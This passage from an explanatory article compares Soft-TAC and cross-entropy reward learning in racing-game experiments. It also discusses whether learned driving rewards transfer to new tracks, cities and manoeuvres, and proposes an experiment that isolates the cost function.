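where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if A is preferable and −1 if B is. The contribution is close to 1 when the reward strongly agrees with the preference and close to −1 when it strongly disagrees. The usual alternative, cross-entropy, maximises the probability of the preferences under the same two-choice formula that Katz and colleagues used for drivers' answers.

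Pairs that the reward gets badly wrong keep influencing the weights under cross-entropy, but eventually have almost no effect under Soft-TAC. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a single-feature reward and five preferences. In four of the pairs, the preferred item is one unit higher on the feature. The fifth pair is mislabelled, and its preferred item is two units lower. With cross-entropy, the best weight is about 0.53, where the mislabelled pair balances the other four. With Soft-TAC, a higher weight always improves the objective, so the final value depends on when training stops.

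For the racing experiment, the game's built-in drivers completed 56 laps of the Circuit de la Sarthe, a fast 13.6-kilometre track. Software ranked the laps by time, producing 1,429 preferences without human judgement. The algorithm learned only the weight on the distance the car advances along the track's centreline at each step. The other weights kept their default values.

For each learned reward, the researchers trained new driving agents on Sarthe. To test transfer, they used the rewards from Sarthe to train other agents on Lago Maggiore, a track with more complicated corners and changes in height. The table shows results for solo laps. A lap counted as incomplete if it took at least 30 minutes.

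| Reward | Weight on progress | Sarthe lap time | Sarthe incomplete laps | Lago Maggiore lap time | Lago Maggiore incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 3.9 to 8.2 | 270.7 s | 1.2 | Fastest | None |
| Default | 1 | 276.0 s | 5.0 | 0.4 s slower | Some |
| Cross-entropy | About 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 | 1.4 s slower | Some |

This tests the reward in a new place, and more directly than most driving experiments do, because the old agent is not reused. The reward also had to work with new vehicles, since the preferences came from 19 cars but each agent learned to drive all 552 in the game.

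The reward learned with Soft-TAC remained useful on the second track, but its advantage over the default changed. On Sarthe, the default's lap time was much closer to cross-entropy's. On Lago Maggiore, the default was only 0.4 seconds behind Soft-TAC and one second ahead of cross-entropy. Increasing the weight on progress beyond 1 may therefore help mainly on fast tracks. The lap times for Lago Maggiore exclude incomplete laps, which slightly favours the two rewards whose runs included them.

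The experiment is also an undemanding test of how well a reward transfers between places. Only one number was learned, and it essentially rewarded driving faster. Progress along the centreline means the same thing on every track, and a faster lap is always better in a time trial. On public roads, a learned cost has to balance several goals, and the right balance may change with the location.

### How readable the racing reward was

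The reward was a linear combination of features, so a person can see that Soft-TAC gave progress a weight several times larger than the default did. The exact weight is less reliable, because it ranged from 3.9 to 8.2 in six repetitions with the same preferences. The cross-entropy weights were much more consistent, at 0.47 to 0.51. Both methods' rewards agreed with about 98 per cent of the preferences, so a high agreement score is little help in predicting which weight will produce the faster car.

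Muslimani and colleagues also trained agents to race aggressively or timidly against 19 opponents on Sarthe. Experts ranked videos of races, and the algorithm learned weights for overtaking and for avoiding collisions. The aggressive reward learned with Soft-TAC had an overtaking weight of about 2.8, compared with a default of 0.5, and almost no collision penalty. The timid reward gave no incentive to overtake and had a much higher collision penalty than the default.

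Some results were easy to predict from these weights. Aggressive agents averaged 24 collisions, and timid ones averaged 1. But someone who understood the weights could still fail to predict that aggressive agents would attempt about as many overtakes as default agents (4.03 and 4.02), even though their reward for overtaking was more than five times as high. Muslimani and colleagues note that heavy contact can cause spins and that leaving the track slows the car, so aggressive driving may have cancelled out its benefits.

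### When the policy fails but the reward still works

A trained agent's policy can fail in a new place even if its reward still ranks trajectories correctly. For example, an agent trained only at junctions with traffic lights may not have learned to look for crossing cars at a give-way line, even though its reward penalises collisions just as heavily there. More training at give-way junctions with the same reward could solve the problem.

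The weights learned beside the busy slip road in the earlier example would make even a perfect planner leave needlessly long gaps elsewhere. More training or better planning wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the planner follow the wrong weights more closely.

*V-Max* (2025) found that driving agents trained by reinforcement learning did worse on a dataset that was not part of their training. This is evidence that policies can be sensitive to a change of data, which is a concern for using a trained agent in a new city. It does not show that the reward had stopped working, because the agents may have met unfamiliar road layouts or the second dataset may have been harder. To test the reward, researchers can use it to train a new agent from scratch on the second dataset and compare that agent with the transferred one. If the new agent drives well, the problem was the old policy rather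 than the reward.

*NOMAD* (2026) adapted driving policies to new cities using a single hand-designed reward. Its results suggest that developers may not need a different reward for every city if the policy can adapt to each one. This is consistent with the idea that rewards transfer more easily than policies. But the results don't show that learned weights are safe to reuse, because a hand-designed reward has no weights fitted to one city's drivers and so cannot have absorbed the effects of that city's slip roads or traffic density.

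Training a new policy does not fully separate the two kinds of failure either, because some rewards are hard to learn from. In another experiment by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. One participant's reward had an alignment coefficient of 0.68, but agents trained with it never landed on the pad. Another participant's reward had a coefficient of only 0.62, yet agents trained with it landed there every time. We cannot tell from the landing rate alone whether the first reward favoured the wrong behaviour in situations that the preferences did not cover or gave the agents too little guidance during training.

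A simpler check is to calculate the learned cost of the human's trajectory and the policy's trajectory in the same scene. Suppose the human merged and the policy stopped. If merging has a learned cost of 4 and stopping has a learned cost of 7, the policy missed a trajectory with a lower learned cost. If the costs are reversed, the cost function itself ranks stopping above merging. Human drivers are inconsistent, so one scene proves little, but a clear pattern over hundreds of scenes would be informative.

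Siebinga and colleagues could apply this check to the runs they already have. If the human lane changes earned a higher total reward than the simulated drivers' collisions, the very short planning period would have at least partly caused the collisions. If the collisions earned more, the features or weights would be wrong regardless of the planning period.

### A test that isolates the cost

To find out whether learned weights transfer to a new manoeuvre, researchers should change the manoeuvre and keep everything else as similar as possible. A site with both car following and merging would let them use the same road and the same population of drivers. The test could work as follows:

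1. Fit the weights to car-following recordings, and save the constants used to scale the features.
2. Generate candidate trajectories for merges by vehicles that were not in those recordings.
3. Choose among the candidates with the car-following weights, and measure the distance between the chosen trajectory and the human's.
4. Repeat the third step with weights refitted to a separate set of merges, and again with an engineer's general-purpose weights.

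The candidates, traffic forecasts, scaling constants and planning period must be identical in every version. Any difference in the results then comes from the weights.

The researchers can express the result as the share of the benefit of learning that transfers:

share = (E₀ − Eₜ) / (E₀ − Eᵣ)

where E₀ is the error with the engineer's weights, Eₜ the error with the transferred weights and Eᵣ the error with the refitted ones. If these errors are 4, 2.5 and 2 metres, 75 per cent of the benefit transfers. If the transferred weights have an error of 4.5 metres, the share is negative, and the car would be better off with the engineer's weights.

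If the refitted weights also do badly, the feature list may lack something that matters in merging. The candidate generator could also have failed to produce a trajectory close to the human's, so the researchers should measure the distance from the human's trajectory to the nearest candidate, which is the lowest error any cost function can achieve. Before starting, they should check that every feature varies among the car-following candidates.

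A second version of the experiment could replace the linear cost with a neural network that scores the same candidates. The network should first match the linear cost on new car-following scenes, so that a poor result in merging is not simply due to too little training data. If the linear cost then kept a larger share of its benefit in merging than the network did, that would be direct evidence that meaningful features help a cost function transfer, and the opposite result would be evidence against it.

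The last stage should be a closed-loop test that checks the car's manoeuvre before measuring its distance from the human's trajectory, as Siebinga and colleagues recommend. A car that fails to merge and stops at the end of the slip road may still stay close to that trajectory for several seconds.
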